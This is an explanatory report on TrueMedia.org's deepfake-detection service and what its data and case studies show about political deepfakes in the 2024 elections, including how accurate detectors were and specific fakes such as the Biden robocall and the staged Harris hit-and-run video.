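# TrueMedia.org's findings on political deepfakes in the 2024 elections

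## What was TrueMedia.org, and what did its founder expect in 2024?

TrueMedia.org was a Seattle nonprofit that ran a free website for checking whether AI had made or altered a political image, video or audio clip. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni founded it because he expected deepfakes to flood the US presidential race. He announced it in January 2024, at the start of a year of elections in the United States, India, the European Union and elsewhere. By the time he closed it a year later, it had analysed more than 60,000 items, which provided evidence about whether his forecast was right.

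The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the technique behind modern AI, with "fake". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, traces it to a Reddit user of that name in 2017 and notes that its meaning has since broadened, leaving several competing definitions. TrueMedia.org's *FAQ* defined a deepfake as any video, photo or audio recording that seems real but that AI has generated or manipulated. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, such as a speech edited to reverse its meaning, a staged scene, or a real photograph of one war with a caption about another. A detector, which is a program that estimates how likely a media item is to be AI-made, can at best catch only deepfakes, because a cheap fake often consists entirely of real footage.

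### A meeting with the president

Etzioni's alarm about deepfakes was unexpected. The New York Times, in *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes*, counted him among the most optimistic AI researchers of the past three decades. He had led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle from 2013 to 2022, and had founded and sold five technology companies. He had warned about AI forgery as early as 2019, but only as a sideline.

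That changed in the summer of 2023, when he joined a small meeting on AI with President Biden and California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In an onstage conversation in October 2024, published by the venture capital firm Madrona as *IA Summit 2024* (2024), Etzioni said he went into the meeting to pitch an exciting idea and came out "very scared about deepfakes". He then looked for detection tools that newsrooms and the public could use and found "a desert". Intelligence agencies and large corporations had such tools, but election officials didn't.

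Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, funded TrueMedia.org through his nonprofit foundation, Camp.org. GeekWire's *New AI nonprofit TrueMedia led by Oren Etzioni* described the cost only as "multimillion-dollar". Aerin Kim, who led the machine-learning team, writes in *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation* that Camp's donation paid for the whole first year of operations. She also writes that work started in December 2023, the first version took three months, and one engineer built the entire back end without pay. GeekWire put the engineering team at about 15 people, including interns and volunteers.

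On 2 April 2024 TrueMedia.org opened the tool to a restricted group. According to Help Net Security's *TrueMedia.org introduces deepfake detection tool*, the group included reporters at accredited news organisations, fact-checkers, government officials, campaign staff, universities and nonprofits. GeekWire's *With elections looming TrueMedia releases AI deepfake detector for journalists* reported that Etzioni wanted as many users as possible but worried that forgers would study the tool to learn how to evade it. The general public got access only in mid-September, about seven weeks before the US vote. For most of the time the service operated, it therefore checked material that journalists and other professionals had chosen to submit.

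### What happened to a submitted item

Users pasted in a link to a social media post or uploaded a file of up to 100 megabytes. On X, anyone could also tag @truemediabot under a post, and a program that checked for new mentions every five minutes would submit the post for analysis. Another program then extracted the image, video or sound from the post. Kim describes this as one of the harder engineering problems, since every platform embeds media differently and many try to block automated downloading.

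If someone had already submitted the same item, TrueMedia.org returned the earlier result immediately. Otherwise, it ran the item through several detectors and returned a result in about a minute.

Most of those detectors belonged to other organizations. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper in which the TrueMedia.org team described its data, lists Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Fraunhofer and Sensity AI as partners. TrueMedia.org paid at least some of them to run their programs alongside its own. To build its own detectors, Kim's team tried every deepfake detection model it could find on the code-sharing site GitHub, kept the promising ones and trained them further. Kim says eight of these models were in service, while GeekWire reports six.

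Some detectors checked faces for signs of swapping or blending, some checked for the marks of particular image generators or for odd visual noise, and some checked audio for voice clones (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person). One of the in-house video models analyzed sampled frames one at a time, while two others checked for inconsistencies between frames. For images, the team first tried rebuilding each picture with an AI image generator and measuring the error, on the theory that such a generator can rebuild AI-made pictures more accurately than photographs. This worked but took too much computing power. The team came to prefer a model that needed less, which turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its features and checks whether those numbers are closer to those of known fakes or known real images.

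TrueMedia.org then combined the scores into one verdict, using what engineers call an ensemble. Kim describes it as a vote that took account of each model's confidence, and credits the idea to Etzioni. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Real detectors' mistakes aren't independent, though. A heavily compressed clip can mislead several at once, and TrueMedia.org warned users that videos with many quick cuts could look suspicious to its detectors even when nobody had faked them. Etzioni said the ensemble was substantially more accurate than any single detector on the items people submitted, and he usually put its accuracy at over 90%.

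TrueMedia.org's tool rated media red for "highly suspicious", yellow for "uncertain" or green for "authentic", and showed the results of the individual detectors underneath. In June 2024 the radio programme Marketplace, in *Do deepfake detectors work?*, tested it on a YouTube video in which an AI-generated Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, announced that he was dropping out of the Republican primary. The tool put a red ring around the video.

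A human might then review the item too. By the autumn, TrueMedia.org had a team of analysts in the United States who checked the machines' results. Etzioni told his Madrona audience that they followed up quickly on "any query".

The tool did not assess whether a clip's message was true. Etzioni insisted that it made "a technical distinction" and that "we don't even do fact-checking". He had a political reason for this as well as a technical one. A nonprofit that ruled on the truth of campaign claims would soon have lost the trust of half the country, but both parties can, at least in principle, accept an answer about whether AI generated or altered a recording. The drawback was that the tool could give a green label to a real video with a false caption and a red label to an obvious AI joke.

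The distinction between detecting fakes and checking facts was a little less clear in practice. In its press release for the September launch, *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024), TrueMedia.org promised voters "the ability to fact-check content instantly", which Etzioni said the tool did not do. One of the in-house audio detectors also transcribed the speech and had a language model assess the wording, the coherence of the story and its "factual alignment", so the plausibility of what a speaker said could count as evidence of whether the audio was AI-generated. Plausibility is not a purely technical clue, but it is a reasonable one, since a recording of a president announcing something absurd is probably fake.

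### Closure, and a second life at Georgetown

On 7 January 2025, TrueMedia.org's *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) gave users until 13 January to download their data. Etzioni cited the high cost of the service as one reason for closing. GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector* reports that the group had considered raising more money or becoming a business, but a business did not fit its charter, and Etzioni had conceived it as a project for 2024. He also conceded to GeekWire that the expected flood of deepfakes had not come.

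Kim's account suggests that a business would have struggled. TrueMedia.org ran a pilot with a leading social media company, and the budget was "surprisingly modest". Kim attributes the modest budget to platforms' ambivalence about detection, since deepfakes keep people entertained and engaged, and volunteer fact-checking by users cost the platforms nothing.

Two weeks after the shutdown, the team published the detection models, the web application and the X bot under an MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code, even commercially. Until then, the organisation had kept its methods secret all year.

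Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy took over the project later in 2025. The initiative's website dates the handover to December 2025, "as the original nonprofit prepared to sunset", which does not fit the service's closure that January. Lisa Singh, a Georgetown computer scientist, directs the project, and Sejin Paik, a former TrueMedia.org product manager, helps lead it. Camp.org still supports it. GeekWire reported that Etzioni had moved on to a new AI start-up and stayed only as an informal adviser.

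The service was supposed to be back online before the end of 2025, but as of December 2026 it is only partly back. TrueMedia's *How It Works* describes a "closed beta" with a waiting list, so the public had no open tool for the 2026 midterms like the one they had in the autumn of 2024. The new version checks images and audio, and TrueMedia's *Tools* lists video as still "to come". It has also dropped Etzioni's old rule, and users can now paste in text and ask whether it is true.

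### The forecast

Etzioni made his best-known prediction before the organisation existed. In December 2023 Fortune carried an Associated Press story on the coming election in which he said, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He added that he couldn't prove it, that he hoped to be proven wrong, and that he was "completely terrified". His examples included Biden being rushed to hospital, a candidate saying words he or she never said, a run on the banks, and bombings that never took place.

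A month later, the founding statement, *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024), again warned of a tsunami, this time of "disinformation". It said the cost of forgery had "plunged sharply", so that anybody could now spread disinformation, as well-funded states had done before. This raised the prospect of "disinformation terrorism". By April, Etzioni had used an AI tool to make a fake picture of himself in a hospital bed as a demonstration. He thought a similar picture of Biden or Donald Trump could swing an election if it appeared just before the vote.

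In ZDNET's *More political deepfakes exist than you think, according to this AI expert*, published in June 2024, TrueMedia.org's founder offered to bet $1,000 at even odds that November would bring "an unprecedented set" of deepfakes. He advised the reporter not to take the bet, since he had more information. The bet was a rather weak test of his prediction, because this was the first US presidential election in which people could produce convincing fakes in seconds with a few clicks, so almost any number would have been unprecedented. In the same interview, he agreed that there "isn't an enormous amount" of deepfakes in public circulation yet. He thought many went unseen on services such as Telegram, and he said his team was already watching "trial runs".

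In October, 34 days before the election, he told the Madrona audience that a tsunami "has not emerged". He now called the volume of fakes "the wrong metric" and pointed instead to how many people saw a given fake. His worry had narrowed to the last 48 hours before the vote and the weeks after it, and to fakes that targeted particular swing states or even single polling stations. His example was Slovakia in 2023, where a fake recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the election spread just before the vote, and the candidate lost.

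Without the metaphor, the forecast comes down to three claims that one can check.

1. Political deepfakes would appear in huge numbers.
2. Convincing ones would be cheap and easy for anyone to make.
3. They might swing an election.

These claims are separate, and any one of them could be true without the others. Few people might make deepfakes even if anyone could use the tools, and a million deepfakes might not change any votes. Some of the claims are also harder to test than others. Etzioni never said how many deepfakes would make a tsunami. He came closest in October, when he remarked that people were not seeing "millions of these per day", which hints at the scale he had once imagined. The claim about cost is the easiest to test, because one can check what the tools cost and how well people and detectors spot the results.

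The claim about swinging an election is the hardest to test because it includes the word "might". When asked in October whether deepfakes had made a difference, Etzioni questioned whether the chance of serious interference was 1 in 1,000 or 5%, and said, "I don't know." One election without serious interference would be only weak evidence against a 5% risk. A fair test has to check both whether a result was overturned and whether there are signs that particular fakes changed what voters believed or did.

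## How much did it find, and how reliable are the numbers?

TrueMedia.org reported in its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology*, that it had analysed more than 60,000 items. This figure includes everything people submitted for checking, whether it proved real, fake or undecidable. In the notice, TrueMedia.org did not report how many items were deepfakes, how many were political, or whether it counted a clip twice when two people submitted it.

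TrueMedia.org does not seem to have published a total of confirmed political fakes elsewhere either. Its September 2024 press release, *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public*, mentioned only "significant deepfakes" from major world events. The organisation also kept its database private during the election, partly to stop other companies from training their detectors on its test material. So the headline figure can't show whether deepfakes appeared in the huge numbers Etzioni had predicted.

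### Inside the material

Deepfake-Eval-2024, the labelled dataset that the team released in March 2025, is the best evidence of what people sent. Chandra and colleagues built it from items that users submitted to TrueMedia.org or flagged on X during 2024.

| | Fake | Real | Total | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 964 | 1,072 | 2,036 | 47% |
| Audio files | 710 | 1,110 | 1,820 | 39% |
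| Images | 1,208 | 767 | 1,975 | 61% |

The rows overlap because the soundtracks of many videos also appear as audio files. (Another table in the same paper has slightly different audio counts, with 814 fakes.) Even with the overlap included, the dataset contains fewer than 3,000 fakes, and not all of them are political. It has fewer than 6,000 files in total, so roughly nine-tenths of the 60,000 analysed items have no public label.

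The files came from 88 web domains. X was the most common source, followed by direct uploads, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The recordings are in 52 languages, though 79% of the material is in English. The fake videos average 60 seconds, compared with 97 for the real ones.

Some of the fakes are lip-syncs, in which AI reshapes a real speaker's mouth to fit new words. Others are face swaps, AI-generated speech, or pictures and videos that AI made from scratch. Less familiar types include videos in which only one of several faces is fake, and videos in which the faces are real but AI has changed an object, a body or the location. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many there were of each type.

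Three experienced labellers and four machine-learning interns classified the items. They tried to find the originals through reverse image searches and searches for quoted words, consulted fact-checkers such as Snopes and AFP, and looked for signs of AI such as merged fingers or lip movements that didn't quite match the sound. They labelled an item fake if AI had made any part of it. They labelled a genuine recording real even if its caption was false, so the "real" column includes cheap fakes of that sort. They usually labelled Photoshopped pictures "unknown", and the team excluded items with that label.

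The labels seem fairly reliable. The team's leader rechecked a random tenth of the data and disagreed with 7% to 9% of the labels, mostly over whether an item could be judged real or fake at all. The leader called an item real that had been labeled fake, or the reverse, for 2.1% of video, 0.6% of audio and no images.

The audio results are the least reliable. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors also rated it fake. The team then tested commercial detectors against those labels, which probably made the detectors look better on audio than they were.

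### Why the shares don't scale up

The dataset can't support the conclusion that TrueMedia.org caught 30,000 deepfakes, which comes from reading the table to mean that about half of the items were fake.

Users mostly sent in things they already suspected, so the share of fakes was far higher than in a social media feed. The dataset also differs from what users submitted. Staff added posts from X that Community Notes, the platform's system of user-written corrections, had flagged as possibly manipulated. They then removed duplicates, items they could not decide on, and all images and videos without a photorealistic face. The face requirement excluded cartoons, but also every scene without people. A fake photograph of a bombed building might therefore have been left out, although bombings that never happened were among the fakes Etzioni had feared most.

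These choices push the share of fakes in different directions, and nobody outside the team can tell by how much. Chandra and colleagues don't report the number of undecidable items, which would have been especially useful for judging how often trained people with time and search engines still could not tell whether an item was fake.

### Was it right nine times out of ten?

Etzioni told GeekWire at the April 2024 launch that his figure of about 90% applied to images, video and audio. That October, in Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *Is It AI?* (2024), he said this meant the tool might get 10 queries in every 100 wrong. Price (2024), in *Q&A*, quotes him as saying that 90% "still means we make plenty of errors".

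TrueMedia.org doesn't appear to have published the test behind the 90% figure, or separate rates for fakes it missed and real items it wrongly flagged as fake. It is also unclear whether the figure describes the software alone or includes the human analysts' corrections, which would have raised the score.

The dataset paper offers a partial check. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven of TrueMedia.org's partner companies, in their December 2024 versions, on items the companies had not seen. The best video model scored 78%, and the next two scored only 66% and 59%. The best audio model scored 89%. The paper gives the best image score as 82% in one table and 86% in another.

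Free, open-source models did much worse, and many were no better than guessing. After the team retrained them on part of the dataset, the best reached 75% on video and 86% on audio. TrueMedia.org had built its own detectors in much the same way.

The paper does not test TrueMedia.org's ensemble, which may have been more accurate than any single detector, so none of this refutes Etzioni, who is a co-author. For video, though, it is hard to see how combining detectors would have improved accuracy. A majority vote of the three best commercial video models would be right about 76% of the time even if their errors were completely independent, which is less accurate than the best model alone.

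Besides the three votes, TrueMedia.org had its own models, transcripts, and searches for earlier copies of the same image. Its daily traffic may also have included easier cases than the dataset does. Accuracy of 90% is believable for images and audio, but doubtful for video without the human analysts.

The retrained open-source audio models were about 7% less accurate on other languages than on English, and about 18% less accurate when music played in the background. With music, the models mostly erred by missing fakes, which matters because forgers often add music. The lower accuracy outside English was also a potential problem for a service that offered to check elections worldwide. The team measured these effects only on open-source models, so the commercial ones may have performed better.

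Video models did badly when only some of the faces in a clip were fake, because most treat a manipulated clip as manipulated throughout. Retrained image models were about 9% less accurate on pictures with text over them, which include many political memes.

### Have detectors improved since?

Later tests give little reason to think that the 2024 results were low by chance. In *Fit for Purpose?*, a study led from Purdue University, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. The database contains political fakes and real items that people had called fake, mostly from the United States.

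Nine commercial image tools scored between 49% and 94%, and three video tools scored between 45% and 77%. Most of the items were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have scored about 86% on the images and 82% on the videos. Four image tools and no video tools beat those scores.

Three of the companies had been TrueMedia.org partners. Reality Defender scored highest on images, at 94%. AI or Not scored 89% on images and 75% on video, while Hive scored 84% and 45%. Lin and colleagues counted memes, cartoons and cheap fakes as fake, so a detector could lose marks for correctly finding no AI in a picture that someone had edited by hand.

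More recently, Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector from their company, BitMind, on Deepfake-Eval-2024, which uses TrueMedia.org's own material. The April 2026 version scored 85.8% on the images and 73.0% on a subset of 814 videos.

They also tested the 2026 detector at a setting strict enough to flag only 1% of real items as fake. It caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos from 2024. These are a company's figures for its own product, so they are unlikely to understate how well it works.

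### What a 90% detector would flag

Even if TrueMedia.org's tool were 90% accurate on both real and fake items, the reliability of a red label would depend on how many of the submitted items were fake. The table shows this for 60,000 items under two made-up assumptions.

| | If 40% are fake | If 5% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes among the 60,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| Fakes that the tool flags | 21,600 | 2,700 |
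| Real items that the tool flags | 3,600 | 5,700 |
| All flagged items | 25,200 | 8,400 |
| False positives among flagged items | 14% | 68% |

The tool performs equally well in both columns. The second column has so many real items that the tool wrongly flags two of them for every fake it catches. Counting red labels there would give nearly three times as many deepfakes as there were.

TrueMedia.org's results were probably closer to the first column, because its users sent in what looked suspicious. A social media company that ran the same tool on every post would get worse results than the second column shows, since probably far fewer than 5% of ordinary posts are political deepfakes. This is one reason to be wary of estimates made by running a detector over a whole platform and counting the posts it flags.

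Real detectors make one kind of mistake more often than the other. In the 82% result for images, the commercial model missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake, and it wrongly flagged only about one real image in a hundred. If 5% of images were fake, roughly a fifth of the model's flags would be false positives, which is much better than 68%.

### A count from outside

Researchers at Northwestern University instead collected only items that someone had already identified as deepfakes. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) searched for deepfakes about the US presidential election that appeared between May and December 2024. They used the same incidents database as the Purdue-led team, fact-checkers such as PolitiFact, Snopes and AFP, and Google Alerts for the word "deepfake".

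This produced 414 items. The researchers dropped 106 that fell outside those months, 59 that were no longer online, 16 that came from websites rather than social media, and 2 from platforms with too few examples. That left 231, of which 169 were images, 38 videos and 24 audio. A video with a fake soundtrack counted as both video and audio, so the number of separate posts is slightly lower than 231.

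Donald Trump appeared in 111 of the 231 and Kamala Harris in 79. Elon Musk, who was not a candidate, appeared in 38, and Joe Biden in 20. By party, 119 showed Republicans, 82 showed Democrats and 30 showed both. Postiglione and colleagues call these people "targets", but the categories are based on who was in the picture, so a flattering image of Trump would count the same as an insulting one.

Of the 231, 149 fall on six days between 14 and 20 August, including 50 on 18 August. The other 82 are spread over almost eight months.

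Postiglione and colleagues link the spike to the Democratic National Convention and suggest that deepfakes tend to appear three or four days before major events. The correlation is weak (0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they acknowledge that it doesn't establish a cause. Nearly two-thirds of the data comes from one week, so the general pattern may mostly reflect that week. There was no comparable rise before the debates. The collection also depended on journalists and fact-checkers, so a burst of press interest in AI images could have produced a spike by itself.

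For the week before the vote, the study's breakdown by party shows no deepfakes of only Democrats or only Republicans. Etzioni was most worried about this period. Their absence is mild evidence against a last-minute wave, though the data would not include a fake that spread briefly and then disappeared, or one that no fact-checker had time to write up.

The figures 60,000 and 231 measure different things. TrueMedia.org counted 60,000 requests, from any country and on any subject, including requests about real recordings. The Northwestern team counted 231 fakes that concerned one election, that somebody had publicly identified, and that were still on social media when the researchers looked. They also merged copies of the same fake across platforms.

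Their count of 231 is probably a minimum. It likely misses most fakes shared in private groups and the many that nobody debunked. The incidents database is broader, since it goes back to 2018 and includes cheap fakes and real items suspected of being fake, but it held only 1,441 images and videos in October 2025. People surely made many more political deepfakes than that in 2024. The public record contains hundreds of documented cases for the US election and, from TrueMedia.org, at most a few thousand confirmed fakes of all kinds worldwide.

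## Which fakes did it single out, and what did they show?

TrueMedia.org kept its database private but published some examples. By the time the service closed, its website had a public gallery of 38 fakes, each with a one-line description. The September 2024 press release, *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public*, also listed four successes. TrueMedia.org picked these cases to impress people, so they are a poor guide to what users typically submitted, but better evidence of which fakes it thought mattered.

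There is no sign that TrueMedia.org was the first to expose any of the fakes described below. In five cases, a journalist or researcher already had doubts and ran the material through the tool. In the others, the only evidence of TrueMedia.org's involvement comes from the organisation itself. Its gallery also includes famous fakes that are older than the organisation, such as the 2023 picture of the Pope in designer clothes. Not being first isn't a failure, because the service was designed to answer queries and did not patrol social media.

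### The TikTok accounts

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported the case with by far the largest audience. In *TikTok Content Farms Use AI Voiceovers to Mass-Produce Political Misinformation*, Palmer and Huet (2024) describe 41 TikTok accounts that used AI voices to narrate political stories in English and French. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the accounts posted 9,784 videos, or about 21 a day. The videos drew more than 380 million views, about 39,000 each. Most of the accounts opened in 2024. On average, each posted at least once a day, and some up to four times.

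One account with more than 200,000 followers told viewers that France's European election of 9 June 2024 had been "rigged". Another, called Xa News, claimed that the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene was pregnant with Donald Trump's child. Seventeen accounts, 14 of them in French, regularly posted false pro-Kremlin stories about the war in Ukraine.

NewsGuard could not find out who ran the accounts. Some used identical scripts with different AI voices, which suggests that at least a few had the same operator. Money is a plausible motive, since 18 accounts seemed to qualify for TikTok's Creator Fund, which paid people with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days according to their views and engagement. In September 2023 NewsGuard had found 17 similar accounts that spread conspiracy theories about celebrities. The format's move from celebrities to politics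 in an election year looks at least as much like a business as a propaganda campaign, although the French accounts could have been both.

The press release credited TrueMedia.org's technology with "identifying" the 41 accounts, which overstates its role. NewsGuard's analysts found the videos by searching for generic terms such as "breaking news" and hashtags such as #Trump and #Russia, then used TrueMedia.org to confirm their findings. They had to work out for themselves that the stories were false.

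Whether these videos were deepfakes is also debatable. The AI voices did not imitate specific people, and plenty of harmless TikTok videos use the same kind of software. Even a viewer who knew a machine was reading the story about Greene could have believed it. AI mainly made the videos cheaper to produce, because nobody had to record thousands of voiceovers.

This is the closest of TrueMedia.org's published cases to the flood that Etzioni had predicted. But the view count covers everything the accounts posted, and Palmer and Huet don't say how many of the 9,784 videos were false. One person could also account for many views.

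TikTok required users to label realistic scenes or people made with AI. On 4 July 2024, none of the false or misleading videos that NewsGuard had identified carried an AI label. TikTok had removed 14 of the accounts by 8 July, and another eight went offline after NewsGuard asked about them. The other 19 were still active on 10 July.

### A Russian broadcast and two Indian endorsements

On 22 March 2024, gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow, and killed at least 139 people, according to NewsGuard (2024). Within hours, the Russian channel NTV broadcast a video in which a Ukrainian official seemed to say that it was "fun in Moscow today" and that he hoped to arrange more of it.

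TrueMedia.org gave two accounts of this fake. Its gallery described a video of "Ukraine's top security official", while its press release described an "audio clip" of a "Ukrainian Defense Minister" taking credit for a "bombing". The gallery was right, as the BBC's *Moscow attack* identifies the man as Oleksiy Danilov, then secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. The BBC found that the forgers had combined footage from two real interviews and had probably used AI to make the voice.

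KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, reports that Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation exposed the video on 23 March. TrueMedia.org did not open its tool to journalists until 2 April, so it can hardly have done more than confirm or repeat what others had found. The clip's voice was AI-generated, but it reached its audience through ordinary television. We have no reliable figure for how many people saw it, but NTV, which aired it, is Russia's third most popular channel.

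The press release also claimed credit for debunking "a fake Bollywood party endorsement" in India's 2024 election, without naming the star. The fake was probably one of two videos that Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya investigated for Reuters in *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election*. The videos seemed to show the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, one in each, criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi and asking people to vote for the opposition Congress party.

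The two videos drew more than half a million views in about a week. One post by Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson with only 16,000 followers, drew 438,000. X had already marked the video as manipulated, but Paul told Reuters that she had thought the man was a lookalike and did not want to delete the post. Reuters could not find out who had made the videos. Both actors called them fake, Khan went to the police, and at least eight fact-checking websites debunked them, so TrueMedia.org was at most one of many to identify them as fake.

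A second Indian case involved H. Vasanthakumar, a Congress politician from Tamil Nadu who died of Covid-19 in August 2020. In April 2024, a two-minute video showed him asking voters to support his son, Vijay Vasanth, who was defending the same seat. Fact-checkers at the news site The Quint ran the clip through TrueMedia.org and another detector, Hive, and both detected the use of AI, according to *This Video of H Vasanthakumar Campaiging For His Son is a Deepfake*.

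The son's own team had made the video and openly said so. TrueMedia.org's gallery fairly described it as "impersonating" the politician, but the script did not hide his death. Kalra and colleagues report that he says in it, "even though my body left you all, my soul is still around". The son had little need of the help, having won the seat in 2021 by more than 137,000 votes, according to The News Minute's *Kanniyakumari Congress candidate has his deceased father’s deepfake campaigning for him*. Other Tamil parties had also made deepfakes of their dead leaders.

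### The American fakes

The best-known American case in the gallery predates the tool. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician made the recording for a political consultant and said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Tuquero (2024) in *‘Not the AI election’*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Within days, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in robocalls. By the end of the year, the consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

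The call is good evidence for Etzioni's claim that convincing fakes would be cheap and easy to make, though it is harder to reconcile with his claim about their numbers. If a fake call from the president could be made for $1, one would expect many more of them, but Tuquero notes that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The penalties may have deterred people.

TrueMedia.org was much more active after a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania on 13 July 2024. The next day, an altered version of a photograph by Evan Vucci of the Associated Press spread online. In the original, three Secret Service agents surround Trump with neutral expressions. In the altered version, they were smiling, and many people who shared it took the smiles as proof that Trump's side had staged the shooting.

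Researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) ran the picture through TrueMedia.org's tool. According to DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024), the tool found substantial evidence of manipulation but could not determine whether it was done with generative AI or ordinary editing software. TrueMedia.org later stated in its gallery, without qualification, that someone had used AI. This was probably right, since Alphonso (2024), in *Trump Rally Shooting*, traced the smiles to FaceApp, a phone app that alters faces with AI.

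Posts on X that mentioned both "Secret Service" and "smiling" drew 1.94 million views in about a month. This is a rough measure of the fake's reach, because it would also include views of posts that debunked the picture. A mistake by Meta probably caused a second burst of posts two weeks after the first. Meta had attached a fact-check to the altered picture, and its systems then wrongly applied the same fact-check to some copies of the real one.

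Journalists also used TrueMedia.org that weekend to check real photographs. GeekWire reports that the tool found little sign of manipulation in Vucci's picture of Trump raising his fist. It also correctly judged a New York Times photograph that seemed to show a bullet in mid-air behind Trump's head to be real. The gallery listed only fakes, so it left these results out, but clearing a real photograph within hours of a shooting may have been more useful than listing a fake that others had already exposed.

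Two weeks later Elon Musk shared a spoof advertisement with his followers on X, who numbered 192 million according to Seed Daily. In it, a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called Biden senile and described Harris as a "diversity hire". The conservative video maker Christopher Kohls had made it from Harris's real campaign advertisement and labelled it a parody, but Musk shared it without the label.

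TrueMedia.org listed the video in its gallery, though the maker had already announced what it was. Indicator, a publication about online deception, doubted that anyone believed Harris had called Biden the "ultimate Deep State puppet", or at least anyone a warning label would have helped. That seems right for people who watched the whole video, but less certain for those who saw only a few seconds while scrolling.

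In another video, Harris appears to ramble, "Today is today. And yesterday was today yesterday." The fact-checking site Lead Stories submitted the clip to TrueMedia.org in July 2024, and the tool reported "substantial evidence" of manipulation. Lee (2024), in *FAKE Video Shows Kamala Harris Saying 'Today Is Today'*, matched the footage to a rally at Howard University in April 2023 and found no such words in the transcript. The news agency AFP had already debunked the clip in May 2023, more than a year before TrueMedia.org's result.

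TrueMedia.org's gallery called this clip of Kamala Harris an "AI generated speech", but Full Fact's *Viral video of Kamala Harris uses impressionist's audio* traces the sound of what appears to be the same clip to a human impressionist. Someone may then have used AI to match Harris's lips to the recording. If so, the video was a deepfake, but the speech was not AI-generated.

Trump posted two of the gallery's images in August 2024. One showed supposed Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts, and the other Harris addressing a Democratic convention decorated with communist symbols. TrueMedia.org gave no audience figures for either image and no evidence that it had exposed them as fakes. Few people probably mistook the convention image for a photograph. It repeated a familiar Republican insult, and Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who helped build the Political Deepfakes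 Incidents Database, told Tuquero that fakes of this sort were "extensions of traditional U.S. political narratives". The picture of the fans was more deceptive because it suggested support from real people. Two other gallery entries showed Swift herself supporting Trump, one with a plate of "Vote Trump" cookies and one with a "Trump won" flag.

### The hit-and-run video

On 2 September 2024 a website posing as a San Francisco television station published a video of a woman in her twenties. She said Harris had hit her with a car in 2011, left her unable to walk and driven away. Czopek and Tuquero (2024), in *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash*, found that the station did not exist and that the police had no record of the crash. One photograph in the video came from an accident in Guam, and two X-rays came from medical journals. Pro-Trump meme accounts and paying X users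 spread the story. One of their posts drew more than 700,000 views and another more than 1.8 million.

TrueMedia.org's gallery listed the video among its deepfakes. La Repubblica's *AI Deepfakes* (2024) reports that the tool gave a 97% chance that AI had made or manipulated the woman's voice and a 73% chance that AI had altered or recreated her face. The Italian newspaper noticed that her teeth seemed to vanish and reappear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 969* also calls the video an AI-generated deepfake.

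Most of the specialists disagreed. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Czopek and Tuquero that the video was most likely "a good old fashioned" cheap fake with a staged interview. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo could not confirm any use of AI. He heard sighs and slurred sounds that AI models had difficulty producing, and he did not find the inconsistent teeth that often reveal a fake. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) attributes the video to a Russian group it calls Storm-1516 and says the group used an on-screen actor.

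US intelligence agencies agreed that Russians had staged the scene. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) cites it as an example of media that foreign actors made by simpler means or only enhanced with AI. This wording does not rule out that someone altered a real actress's voice, which would explain the 97% score. Lyu's observations about the sound count against that explanation, so the score was probably a false positive.

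The French government's security secretariat, SGDSN, reviewed 77 operations by Storm-1516 and found that the group used both deepfakes and amateur actors, so knowing who made the video doesn't show how it was made. SGDSN attributes to the group the story that Barack Obama was involved in the Trump shooting, and TrueMedia.org's gallery also includes a deepfake of Obama on that theme.

The gallery had other doubtful entries besides the hit-and-run video. It included a fake news article about absentee ballots, although text fell outside TrueMedia.org's own definition of a deepfake. It also included the Mother's Day photograph that the Princess of Wales said she had edited herself, which had nothing to do with an election. Counting all 38 entries as political deepfakes therefore overstates the total.

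### What the makers wanted

Some of the makers plainly wanted to deceive, since the Biden call, the Danilov broadcast and the hit-and-run video only worked if people believed them. The Danilov broadcast and the hit-and-run video came from Russia, and the hit-and-run video probably needed no AI.

Kohls and whoever made the fake of Harris's communist convention were making satire, though satire can also be an attack. The Bollywood clips and the Swift pictures invented endorsements to win support for a party or candidate. Vijay Vasanth's team also wanted support, but the family of the man it used was involved. Many of the TikTok accounts were probably trying to make money, and they had a far larger known audience than any other case here.

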